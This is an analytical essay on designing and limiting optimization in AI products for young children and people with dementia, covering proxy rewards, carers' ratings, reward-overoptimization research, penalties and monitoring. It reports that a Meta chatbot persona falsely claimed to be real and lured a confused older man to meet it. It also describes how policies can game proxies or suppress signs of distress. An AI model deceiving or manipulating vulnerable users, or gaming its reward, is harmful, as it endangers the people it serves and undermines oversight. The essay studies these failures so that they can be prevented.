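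Respecting autonomy is harder still, because sometimes the person's wishes harm her. One woman with diabetes and cancer wanted more than ten popsicles a day, which upset her stomach and disrupted her blood sugar. Carers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse. Kubota and colleagues would rather the robot gave an explanation or changed the subject, but they admit that steering her away from what she wants also limits her freedom.

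### A death after chats with a Meta persona

Manipulative design was mostly a prediction when Kubota and colleagues wrote about it, but a case in March 2025 provided a real example of part of what they described. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, died after setting out to meet "Big sis Billie", Meta's chatbot persona. He had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away, so he had no diagnosis.

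The whole conversation on Facebook Messenger was about a thousand words long. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot flirted with him, said it had feelings for him and proposed meeting in person. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it told him it was and gave him an address in New York. The chat opened with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the chatbot's name.

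His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. They didn't know who he was going to meet. He left that evening, fell in the dark while hurrying to the train, and died of his injuries three days later.

Current and former employees told Reuters that Meta's chatbot policies reflected its emphasis on boosting engagement. Two people said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta's internal guidelines did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting that users meet them. Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it allowed this.

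This doesn't show that Meta trained the persona to maximize engagement, or that the persona had learned to target confused users. Four months later, it was still sending flirtatious messages to a Reuters reporter and suggesting dates, which makes it more likely that it treated everyone this way. A healthy adult might have laughed at the messages or closed the chat.

One case can't show how common such harm is, and a man in his condition might have fallen on another evening walk. But it does show that a label can fail to protect someone who is confused, particularly when the chatbot contradicts it, and that message counts are a poor measure of company. A developer who wants a product to increase its user's contact with other people should count the time the user spends with them and exclude conversations with the product.

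## Can carers, or the user's own emotions and refusals, replace the user's judgment?

Developers who can't rely on a user's judgment can ask the people closest to her, but those people see only part of her life and have needs of their own. Thongbue Wongbandue's wife and daughter, for example, could tell that something was wrong, but they didn't know whom he was going to meet. Developers can also observe the user's own reactions. She may smile, cry or push the tablet away even if she can't say whether the AI is doing her any good.

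### How adults judge a still child

Parents are the obvious people to ask about a four-year-old. To find out how adults recognize learning, Shepherd recruited 200 Americans online and showed each two five-second videos of the same child actor watching a screen. The child's eyes stayed on the screen in both videos, but the child sat still in one and fidgeted with their hands in the other. Shepherd excluded seven adults who couldn't pick out the video with more movement. Among the other 193 adults, 171 thought the child was learning more in the still video, and 181 thought the child was more focused in it.

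In the toy-monster experiment, fidgeting didn't predict how many names a child learned, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest link. The adults also had to choose one of two videos and couldn't answer that they couldn't tell. A faint hunch counted the same as certainty, so the 89% agreement measures how common the assumption is but not how firmly people hold it.

Even a parent's faint hunch could mislead a developer. The moving backgrounds in the toy-monster experiment made children sit stiller and look longer, so parents asked to choose between the two versions would probably prefer the moving one. Looking time, stillness and parents' opinions would then all favor a version that did not detectably teach children more words. They would seem to confirm one another, but all three may only reflect how strongly the picture holds the child's attention.

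Hope can also make parents' general impressions too favorable, as the unblinded ADHD trials showed. A parent who writes down each new word she hears her child say at home is reporting events, so hope and assumptions about stillness are less likely to influence her report.

### Carers' ratings in dementia

Researchers have compared carers' answers with users' own most thoroughly in dementia. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which a person with dementia and a carer both rated that person's quality of life on the same questionnaire. Carers usually gave the lower rating. The size of the gap depended on whether the questionnaire asked carers for their own view or asked them to answer as the person would.

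| What the carer rates | How much lower than the person's own rating | Agreement, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Her life as the carer sees it | 0.53 standard deviations | 0.26 |
| Her life as she would rate it | 0.25 standard deviations | 0.36 |

The agreement figures come from only six of the studies, but they are low for both questions. In one study, the same carers answered both questions on a scale from 13 to 52. People with dementia rated their own lives 34.7 on average. Carers' ratings averaged 32.1 when they tried to answer as the person would and 29.5 when they gave their own view.

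We can't tell from a disagreement alone who is right. Engel and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with dementia compare themselves with others of their age, while carers compare them with who they used to be, and both comparisons are reasonable. When carers gave their own view, the gap between the two sets of ratings grew from 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia to 1.28 in severe dementia, though the second figure is based on only four comparisons of carer and patient ratings. A woman with severe dementia may find the questions too hard, or her husband may be grieving for abilities that she no longer misses. If the music tablet is meant to give her pleasant evenings, her own feeling is the outcome to measure, and his grief would distort the score.

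Carers are better at judging what they can observe. Their ratings are closer to the person's own for mobility than for emotional wellbeing, and ISPOR's *Mapping EQ-5D-5L Utilities in Dementia* concludes that carers are the better judges of self-care and usual activities. The husband is therefore a good source on whether his wife slept or ate her dinner.

A carer may be less good at reporting change. *Health-related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia* (Buchholz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 174 pairs of people with dementia and their carers on five aspects of health, and only nine pairs agreed on all five. Carers chose the middle answers twice as often as the people they cared for. Their ratings made people without problems look worse and people with problems look better. A system that learned from such ratings would get a weak signal when a good week turned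 into a bad one.

Combining the two ratings can change the score even when neither person's opinion has changed. The trial reported in *Digital music intervention and music therapy across the dementia care continuum* averaged the person's rating and the carer's when both were available and otherwise used the only one available. In Engel and colleagues' pooled results for the most common questionnaire, people with dementia rated themselves at 34.7 and carers rated them at 30.4, which gives an average of about 32.5. If a woman with these ratings becomes too tired to fill in the form, her score falls by about two points. In a randomized trial this affects both groups and may roughly cancel out, but a tablet that adapts to her alone would wrongly attribute the drop to the last song it played.

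### How the carer's own day enters the rating

Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of life in dementia*, followed 175 people with dementia and their carers for a year. Carers rated the person's health on a line from 0 to 100, then rated their own. The correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.43 across visits. Carers who were happier with their own lives overall also gave higher ratings to the person they looked after.

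Arons and colleagues conclude that carers project part of their own quality of life onto the other person. That is plausible, but the correlation between carers' ratings and their own quality of life could also arise because looking after somebody who is doing badly makes a carer's life worse. The correlation was weaker, and no longer significant, when carers answered questions about specific matters such as walking and pain. *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients* also found that carers' ratings were related to their own mood, and calls the questionnaire it used "useless" for research on dementia.

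Professional carers are not neutral either. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies in which staff and relatives gave similar ratings on average. But staff who were distressed, burnt out or unhappy at work rated residents' quality of life lower. Residents' challenging behavior was linked to lower ratings from staff but not from relatives. Staff may see more of this behavior, because it often happens during washing and dressing, and a resident who hits out may well be miserable. But the behavior also makes staff's work harder, which could itself lower their ratings.

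One of these studies recorded how often staff restrained residents. Where observers saw more restraint, relatives rated residents' quality of life about six points lower. Staff rated it less than two points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates are uncertain enough that relatives and staff may not really differ, but the result is a reason for caution about training a system on staff ratings. A resident who can't get up causes staff less trouble, and their ratings may barely reflect her low quality of life.

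A small calculation shows how an honest carer can steer a system the wrong way. Suppose the husband's rating of an evening is

rating = benefit to her + k × relief for him

where k is how much his own relief affects the rating. A lively playlist gives her 5 points of benefit and gives him 1 point of relief, because she wants to dance and he has to stay close in case she falls. A drowsy playlist gives her 3 points and him 6. If k is above 0.4, the drowsy playlist gets the higher rating, and a bandit algorithm will settle on it. He hasn't lied to anyone, since a quiet evening feels to him like a good one.

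His relief matters too, because an exhausted husband may be unable to go on caring for her at home, which would probably be worse for her than a dull playlist. But the tablet should ask about his relief in a separate question, so that the people responsible can see what she gives up for it and decide whether that is fair.

A different rater sometimes helps. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020), a Japanese survey of home care, found that nurses' ratings of quality of life matched the reports of people with dementia better than family members' ratings did.

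### Three standards for deciding on another's behalf

Doctors and courts have developed standards for making decisions on behalf of people who can't decide for themselves, and each standard would give software a different objective.

| Standard | Question | Objective for the music tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment | What would she have chosen if she were able? | Match a prediction based on her earlier choices |
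| Best interests | What would do her the most good? | Raise a weighted total of sleep, calm, enjoyment and so on |
| Will and preferences | What does she want, as far as anyone can tell? | Keep offering choices she can understand, and follow them |

Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to work out what the person would want now if she could still decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that this standard rests on respect for her autonomy. The standard suits software well because recommenders predict choices from past data. In 2024 the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing to predict which treatment she would choose.

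*Substituted judgment, procreative beneficence, and the Ashley treatment* (2015) notes the objection that surrogates may not be able to predict reliably what the person would have chosen. The dementia ratings support this. Asking carers to answer as the person would, a form of substituted judgment, halves the average gap but leaves agreement at 0.36.

The second objection would remain even if the predictions were perfect. Suppose the woman used to play in a string quartet and despised sentimental pop songs, but now sings along to them with obvious pleasure. A system that predicts her choices from her record collection will play Haydn. *Consent for others* describes this conflict between a person's critical interests, meaning what she valued for her life as a whole, and her welfare now. The stakes are low with songs, and it would be unkind to withhold the ones she enjoys. The decision is harder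 if she once said that she never wanted a machine to speak to her in her daughter's voice, but now lights up whenever it does.

The best-interests standard is the closest to an ordinary reward function, because somebody lists what is good for the user, measures each item and adds up the results. As with any incomplete objective, the system may sacrifice whatever the list leaves out. The weights also reflect the values of whoever chose them, so a designer who gives calm a high weight has decided that the user should be calm.

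The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the "best interests" standard for adults. In 2014 the committee, which monitors how countries apply the UN disability convention, said that support must respect a person's "rights, will and preferences" (UN News, 2014). If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, decisions should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences instead of what others consider best for them. A United Nations (2018) correction counts decisions based on a person's objective "best interests" as substitute decision-making, which the committee wants governments to abolish. The committee was still telling them to do so in 2025, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025), and many haven't complied.

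The committee was writing about legal capacity, but its standard, applied to software, describes a procedure more than a quantity to maximize. The tablet would offer two songs with pictures, wait, watch what she does and try again another day. The legal scholar Paul Skowron argues that the "best" interpretation of somebody's will can't simply mean the true one. If he is right, predicting her choices more accurately wouldn't be enough to meet the standard.

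The four-year-old, by contrast, has never been able to make a considered choice about her education, so carers have no past choices from which to infer what she would want. The disability convention itself makes best interests a primary consideration for children. When adults choose an objective for her, such as how many words she knows weeks later, they are judging what is in her best interests. Her own wishes still matter for how the app pursues that objective, and especially for when it stops.

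### A robot that learned from children's faces

Some researchers have tried to build the child's reactions directly into the objective. Park, Grover and colleagues, in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (2019), placed a small furry robot called Tega in schools near Boston for three months. Each child had six to eight weekly sessions in which Tega told a story from a picture book, asked questions about it and invited the child to retell it. The children were four to six years old, and all were bilingual or learning English.

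Reinforcement learning trained a separate policy for each child, which chose the next book from 81 that literacy experts had selected. The reward gave equal weight to engagement and learning:

reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

The engagement score depended on the child's face and on whether she answered the robot's question. Software rated how active her face was, and the system placed each reading in a band, n, from 1 to 4, based on her range in the first session. If she answered, the score was 25n. If she didn't, it was 25(n − 5), which is always negative. The learning score was −100 if her retelling contained no matching phrase from the story, 0 if the matching phrase was easy for her, 50 if it had either grammar at or above her level or a new word, and 100 if it had both.

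| Response from a child who answers | Engagement | Learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively face, retells an easy phrase | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Calm face, retells a new word in easy grammar | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Calm face, retells a new word in harder grammar | 25 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Lively face, retells nothing | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The learning term prevents the worst outcome, because excitement alone scores nothing. But the first two rows show that an exciting story with no new language can score higher than a quieter one that taught the child a word.

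Park and colleagues compared this robot with one that followed a fixed sequence of books and with no robot. Experts had put 25 unfamiliar words in four stories that both robots told. The children took a test on these words, choosing from four pictures for each, so guessing would get 25% right.

| Group | Children | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 23 | 21% | 25% |
| Fixed sequence | 22 | 25% | 39% |
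| Learned policy | 22 | 26% | 49% |

The advantage over the fixed sequence was about two and a half words per child (p = 0.028). This is an encouraging result from real four- to six-year-olds. The test came after the last session, so it included words from stories the children had heard weeks before.

However, we can't tell from this experiment whether using the children's facial expressions helped. It didn't include a robot that personalized its stories while ignoring emotion, so the benefit may have come entirely from the learning half of the reward or from keeping track of which words each child knew. The policies were also still changing at the end. Each policy covered 120 combinations of situation and action, and each combination had come up fewer than four times on average.

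The engagement results are also less clear than they look. Wrist sensors recorded higher skin conductance, which rises with arousal, in the children whose robot adapted to them. But it was higher even during the greeting, before the robot had told that day's story. The children may have been looking forward to the story, or this group may have had higher readings anyway. They also leaned towards the robot and leaned back more often. This group learned the most, so an observer who took stillness as a sign of learning would have ranked the two robot groups in the wrong order.

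Later work from the same project kept both aims. *Development, Deployment and Evaluation of Personalized Learning Companion Robots* (Breazeal, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes sending robots to children's homes during the pandemic and using emotional cues to maximize "engagement and learning". A 2022 poster with the same title covers assessing reading skills and personalizing the robot's behavior to maximize engagement. If engagement is the only reward for that behavior, the reward does not restrain a robot that has learned to be exciting.

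### Reading feelings from a face

Park and colleagues' software measured how active a child's face was, not how happy the child was. A child frightened by a wolf in a story and one delighted by it may both have very active faces. This hardly mattered for the story robot, since experts had chosen all the books, but it would matter a great deal for a music tablet that had to tell joy from alarm.

A child's face may also reveal little at a given moment. In Park and colleagues' data, children's faces were more active just before questions they answered than before those they ignored. Park and colleagues call the two signals highly correlated, but the effect was small, though statistically reliable. It was r = 0.095 across both robot groups, or less than 1% of the variation, and r = 0.24 in the personalized group, or about 6%.

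Programs that name an emotion have a harder task. A 2019 review of research on facial expressions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and often make the face without feeling the emotion. Adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Software that recognized every scowl could therefore still be wrong about anger. Face analysis is also less accurate for people with dementia, according to the work on personalized care robots. The law restricts its use in some settings.

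Rare feelings make this worse. Suppose the woman is distressed during 2% of the minutes when music is playing. A detector notices 80% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. In an average hour it will raise about four alarms:

real alarms: 60 × 0.02 × 0.80 ≈ 1

false alarms: 60 × 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 3

Three out of four alarms are false, but the detector can still be useful if an alarm only turns the music down and prompts her husband to check on her. Using the detector as a reward is much riskier, because a policy trained to reduce alarms will find songs that upset her without triggering an alarm as well as songs that don't upset her, and it has no way to distinguish them.

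### Choosing how hard to play

A child's choices may be more informative than her facial expressions. The app could let her choose between easy and hard words and treat her choice as a sign of what suits her.

The child's choice of difficulty depends on what she thinks she is playing for. Joshua Rule, Junyi Chu and colleagues found that children aged five to ten made a task easier for themselves when they wanted to win and harder when they were playing for fun. If the picture-word app awards a star for each correct tap, she will probably think the aim is to win and choose easy words. The system would then record easy words as her preference, even though its stars had led her to choose them.

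Her choice also depends on how well she thinks she has done. The Brown Daily Herald's *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* (2026) reports research led by Sarah Kiefer in which young children considered how well they thought they had done on earlier hard tasks when deciding whether to try another. Children under seven tend to overestimate their performance, so an app that celebrates every tap, right or wrong, might lead a struggling child to choose words that are far too hard.

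Developers can still learn things from a child's choices that they can't learn from her correct taps, such as when she often picks the tricky words with nothing at stake. But her choices are informative only if the policy has no control over the stars, the praise or the way the app presents the options.

### Assent and dissent

Research ethics treats agreement and refusal differently. When a child takes part in a study, a parent gives legal permission, and the child, if old enough, gives assent. United States regulations define assent as positive agreement, so a failure to object doesn't count. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, researchers should also seek assent from adults who can't give valid consent, where they are able to give it, and should respect their dissent. People can dissent without words, as when a man with advanced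 dementia turns his head away or pulls off a sensor.

Park and colleagues report that parents consented to the storytelling study, but they don't mention asking the children.

Developers could apply this asymmetry to products. The woman's silence while the tablet plays doesn't mean she agrees to it, especially since apathy is common in dementia and may leave her sitting through music she dislikes. The tablet can stop after a few songs and continue only if she reaches for it, nods or says yes, so that she can refuse by doing nothing. Preschoolers using the "Coco's Videos" app often put the tablet away themselves when a playlist ended.

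It may seem natural to go further and train the system to cause as little refusal and distress as possible. The trouble is that the system can observe only the signs. Write

S = D × x

where D is how distressed the person is and x is how freely she shows it. A policy that is penalized for S can reduce D by finding better music, or it can reduce x. It might play something so loud and bright that a crying child stares at it, or make her so drowsy that she stops protesting. The score improves by the same amount either way. The moving backgrounds reduced fidgeting in a similar way. In a care home, restraint reduces pacing without touching whatever made the resident want to get up.

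Distress works better as a limit than as something to optimize. When the child pushes the tablet away, a fixed rule that the policy can't change ends the session. The developers don't need to know how distressed she is or how to weigh her distress against learning three new words. If the rule ends a session by mistake, she loses a few minutes with the app.

Even with a limit, training can favor a policy that suppresses the signal if stopping reduces its reward. Suppose the app earns one point per minute and a child would normally refuse after five minutes of a twenty-minute session. A policy that keeps her too absorbed to refuse earns 20 points instead of 5. Scoring the average per minute removes that gain, because five good minutes then score as much as twenty. The simulated reminiscence robot had the opposite arrangement, with a heavy penalty for sessions that ended early.

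The strongest objection to treating every refusal as final is that people refuse things they need. Children refuse vegetables, and people with dementia refuse medicine and washing. American research rules allow a child's refusal to be overridden when a study offers an important health benefit that is available nowhere else. A similar exception wouldn't apply to a picture-word app or a music tablet, because stopping does no serious harm. Another attempt might be justified with software that guides someone through rehabilitation exercises. A person who knows the patient should make that decision, because the software is optimized for a score that rises when the patient continues.

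The record of refusals is still useful to the developers, provided the policy never trains on it. A sudden rise in refusals after an update is a good reason to withdraw the update. A fall is harder to interpret, because the users may be more content or the new version may have made refusing harder. Somebody has to watch a few sessions in person to find out which.

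## How can optimization be limited when no objective is fully trusted?

Just as a fixed rule can end a session when a child pushes the tablet away, developers can restrict the rest of the system without waiting for a perfect objective. Several of their options fit into one formula. Let M be the measured score, π the policy that the system is learning, and π₀ a policy that people already trust, such as a sequence of words that teachers wrote. The system should

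maximize E[M] − β × distance(π, π₀), subject to E[distress] ≤ c

Here β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the trusted policy, and c is the most distress the developers allow. If β is zero and c is very high, this is ordinary maximization. Developers can also stop the search early, shorten the list of things the system may do, or check from outside whether users are better off.

### Stopping at a target

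The simplest limit is a target score at which the system stops optimizing. The picture-word app could try to raise correct taps to 80% and then stop changing its policy. This assumes someone knows how high the score can go before it stops tracking the benefit. In the earlier stimulation example, where attention keeps rising after the benefit has peaked, an attention target of 1 is ideal and a target of 3 does harm. A target also doesn't restrict how the system reaches it, and a glowing picture will bring correct taps to 80% faster than teaching will.

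*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) mentions alternatives to full maximization. One of these, the quantilizer, handles the second problem better. It takes the options a trusted policy would use, keeps the best-scoring share, and picks one at random. Suppose one of the app's 1,000 activities has the earlier bug that counts every touch as a correct tap. A maximizer will always choose that activity, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will choose it only 1% of the time.

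The drawback is a smaller benefit. If a quarter of the variance in scores comes from true teaching value, as in the earlier example of the lucky winner, a random pick from the top 10% has an expected value of about 0.9, compared with 1.6 for the top scorer in a library without bugs. The protection also weakens with repetition, since an app that makes 200 such picks a week will choose the faulty activity about twice.

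### Limits and approved actions

Hard limits forbid certain actions regardless of the score. The music tablet might stop after 40 minutes and never exceed a certain volume. Such rules are easy to check, but they protect only against dangers that somebody thought of. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A system rewarded for longer sessions will also tend to use the full 40 minutes, so the maximum can become the usual session length.

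A limit on distress should apply to each person rather than to the average across users. If the average may not exceed 2% of listening time, a service with 100 users can meet the limit while two of them are distressed the whole time they listen.

A short list of approved actions restricts the search more tightly. In the tutoring experiments, policies tended to do best when they used a theory of memory to choose separate items to practise. Using an approved list relies on the experts having judged each option correctly and on the options remaining harmless in any order. If the list contains nothing suitable for a particular child, the system cannot learn to help her.

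### Staying close to a trusted policy

A penalty lets the system try new things but makes it pay for them. In the stimulation example, M = s and the benefit is V = s − s²/2. Let the trusted policy be an app with no celebrations at all, so s = 0, and let the penalty be βs²/2. The system then maximizes

s − βs²/2

The slope of this expression is 1 − βs, which is zero at s = 1/β.

| Penalty weight β | Stimulation chosen | Benefit to the child |
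|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3 | −1.5 |

A weight of 1 is best. Doubling it removes a quarter of the child's benefit, while halving it removes all of it, so a penalty that is too heavy is safer than one that is too light. The developers can't find the right weight from their attention data, because attention keeps rising down the table as the penalty gets lighter. They have to measure the benefit itself for at least a few values of β, starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it as long as the benefit grows.

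Even a well-chosen weight suits only the children it was tested on. For a child who is overloaded more easily, the benefit might be s − s². With β = 1 she gets no benefit, although half as much stimulation would have helped her. A separate limit on stimulation is also useful. If the app can never exceed s = 1.5, even the reckless choice of β = 1/3 leaves the average child with a benefit of 0.375.

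The penalty must also grow faster than the score. If it were βs instead of βs²/2, the system would maximize (1 − β)s, so for any β below 1 it would select the highest stimulation available, as it would with no penalty.

### Research on penalties

Chatbot developers have used such penalties for years. They usually measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new policy favors replies that the original model would rarely have given. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as this distance increases. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller models.

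The true score, as the large model judged it, first rose and then fell. When the system wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was close to

true score = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower fall.

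The penalty is popular, but it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the original policy, the true score was about the same with or without it. The researchers caution that this could depend on their settings. They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different training methods, since a small but well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. For example, a talking app's replies could all stay close to its original policy except for one that pleads with a child not to leave.

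*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the known bias toward long answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much is known about the true outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out the relation for preference data. With N comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

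√min(log N, K)

So K should be about log N. Moving further adds risk without adding benefit. Because this limit grows logarithmically, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles the useful distance and raises the gain by about 41%. In tests with a large reward model as the judge, a curve of this shape closely fitted the results.

However, the comparisons in this model reflect what is truly better, though sometimes with noise. If four-year-olds tap the smiling face whenever they see confetti, a million taps will show only that they like confetti, but the formula will wrongly permit a large move.

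Laidlaw and colleagues deal with the more general case in which the proxy merely correlates with the truth. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and let D be the new policy's distance from it. With both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − D√(1 − r²)] / r

Suppose an update raises correct taps by 0.45 standard deviations and D is 0.5. If r is 0.8, the children are guaranteed a true gain of at least 0.19. If r is 0.4, the lower bound is slightly negative, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. A weaker proxy therefore needs a heavier penalty, and estimating r requires measuring the true outcome under the trusted policy.

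D in this formula is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare behavior much more severely than KL divergence does. D compares the situations that the two policies lead to, as well as their actions. If a tablet plays each song a little louder than the last, each choice is ordinary, but after a month the music is deafening. A penalty on unusual situations would count this change, which a penalty on unusual actions alone could miss.

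Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds in simulations. In one, a program gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy gave more weight to saving money on insulin than to the patients' health. In another, a program set lockdown rules in a pandemic, and the proxy left out the rules' political downsides. In the third, self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers, and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely.

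| True score (higher is better) | Insulin | Pandemic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 | −12.3 | −2.3 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.6 | −57.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on unusual actions | −74.8 | −12.3 | −1.3 |
| Proxy, penalty on unusual situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.2 | −1.2 |
| Trained on the true score | −43.4 | −2.7 | −0.9 |

The broader penalty beat the trusted policy in all three cases. In the pandemic case, it achieved only a small part of the gain from training on the true score, so a penalty can make a bad proxy safe but still produce little of the possible gain. These results use the penalty weight that did best on the true score in each case. A developer who can't see that score might pick a much worse weight.

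### A reward with a cost for bothering people

Oralytics, an app for adults at risk of dental disease, combines several of these limits in a system that patients have used. An electric toothbrush records how each patient brushes. Twice a day, an hour before the usual brushing time, an algorithm decides whether to send a prompt to the patient's phone.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain how they built its reward. The health measure is

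Q = min(seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, 180)

Dentists recommend 120 seconds. The ceiling of 180 is there so that the algorithm gains nothing from making people brush too long.

Prompts can help today and still do harm later, because people who get too many start to ignore them. The algorithm is a type of contextual bandit, which looks only at the immediate reward, so the researchers subtracted a cost from Q whenever it sends a prompt:

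- 100 points if the person has been brushing well (a recent average above 111 seconds) and has had prompts at more than about half of recent opportunities
- 100 points if the person has had prompts at more than about 80% of them, however well they brush

When both apply, the cost is 200. A single session can't score above 180, so such a prompt can never pay for itself.

Experts on the team chose the thresholds. To choose the two weights, the researchers simulated trials with 72 users, whose responsiveness fell slightly, by half, or to zero after too many prompts. They judged each pair of weights by brushing quality alone, both on average and for the user at the 25th percentile. A penalty of zero did worst in every case. They planned to use 100 for both weights, as a compromise, and to review this as more data came in.

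This is a sensible procedure, but the simulation was unlikely to show that the cost was unhelpful. It drew on the brushing records of 13 people, none of whom had received prompts, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond to prompts and tire of them. Their simulated users tired at exactly the thresholds in the cost formula. The result supports having some cost if people behave that way, and only a trial can establish whether they do.

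### Watching the algorithm at work

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the safeguards in the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 adults from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days. The algorithm chose only whether to send a prompt. Other software picked the content at random from three categories, such as a chance to win a gift for charity. Staff checked every day that nobody was getting too many prompts or too few. The probability of a prompt also had to stay away from 0 and 1, so that the algorithm kept experimenting and the researchers could later compare what followed a prompt with what followed none.

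*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible faults by urgency. Red faults affect participants or ruin the data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green ones only need documenting. Each morning the system also prepared a schedule for all of a person's remaining days, which the app could follow if the algorithm failed. The algorithm failed twice, affecting more than 20 people each time. The checks never found an unreasonable number of prompts from the algorithm. But early in the trial, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled. Another part of the software had sent out blank schedules.

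This kind of monitoring shows whether a system works as its designers intended, but what they intended can still be wrong. The same paper describes MiWaves, an app meant to reduce cannabis use among 18- to 25-year-olds. Its algorithm's reward was based on engagement with the app and its prompts. The system could pass every check while users opened the app more and used as much cannabis as before.

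The Oralytics data also show how little an algorithm can learn from a small trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports usable data from 72 people, with 140 decisions each. That was too little to learn a separate policy for each person, so the algorithm learned one shared policy from everyone's data. In a simulation of the trial built from those data, the shared policy averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing and separate policies averaged 69.4.

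They then tested whether what the algorithm had learned was real. For each of 16 kinds of situation, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, and compared the results with the actual trial. The evidence that prompts helped poor brushers held up in one evening situation. In a morning situation, the algorithm's confidence that prompts worked had also grown steadily, but the simulations with useless prompts often showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the algorithm's estimates would have concluded that prompts worked in both situations.

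### Held-out tests and when to stop

A held-out measure can catch harms that all these limits miss, if somebody decides in advance what result will stop the system. For the picture-word app, the rule might be to restore the teachers' word sequence if children using the adaptive version know at least two fewer of the forty words on the delayed test. Without such a rule, a team that has spent a year on the new version may find reasons to keep it running while they wait for more data.

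The first difficulty is that test results arrive late. If the app updates its policy every night and tests children four weeks after a lesson, the policy will have changed 28 times by the time of the test. The developers have to freeze the policy long enough to test it.

Noise can also cause false alarms. If a harmless version has a 5% chance of failing each monthly check, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lets real harm go on for longer. For a product that children can easily do without, a false alarm is better than a delay in catching real harm.

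A held-out measure also becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they try 20 versions that are all equally good and test each on 100 children. The winner will look about 0.19 standard deviations better than average through luck alone, which is more than the real benefit in the Taipei programming trial. If they keep the winner and repeat the process, they are optimizing for the test, even though the algorithm never uses it. They need a second test with different words, kept by someone outside the team until the version is final.

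The measure should also differ enough from the reward to provide an independent check. In the first Oralytics trial, the main analysis used brushing quality, which made up most of the algorithm's reward. A dental exam for decay would be more independent, but it could take years to show a difference.

### A permanent comparison group

Even a good held-out measure needs a comparison group, because children learn words and people with dementia decline with or without the system. Developers can randomly assign some new users to the trusted policy and keep them on it. The first Oralytics trial had no such group. According to its registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, all participants were in a single group, and prompts were randomly sent or withheld at each brushing time. That design can show whether a prompt improves the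 next brushing, but not whether people brush better with the whole program than without it.

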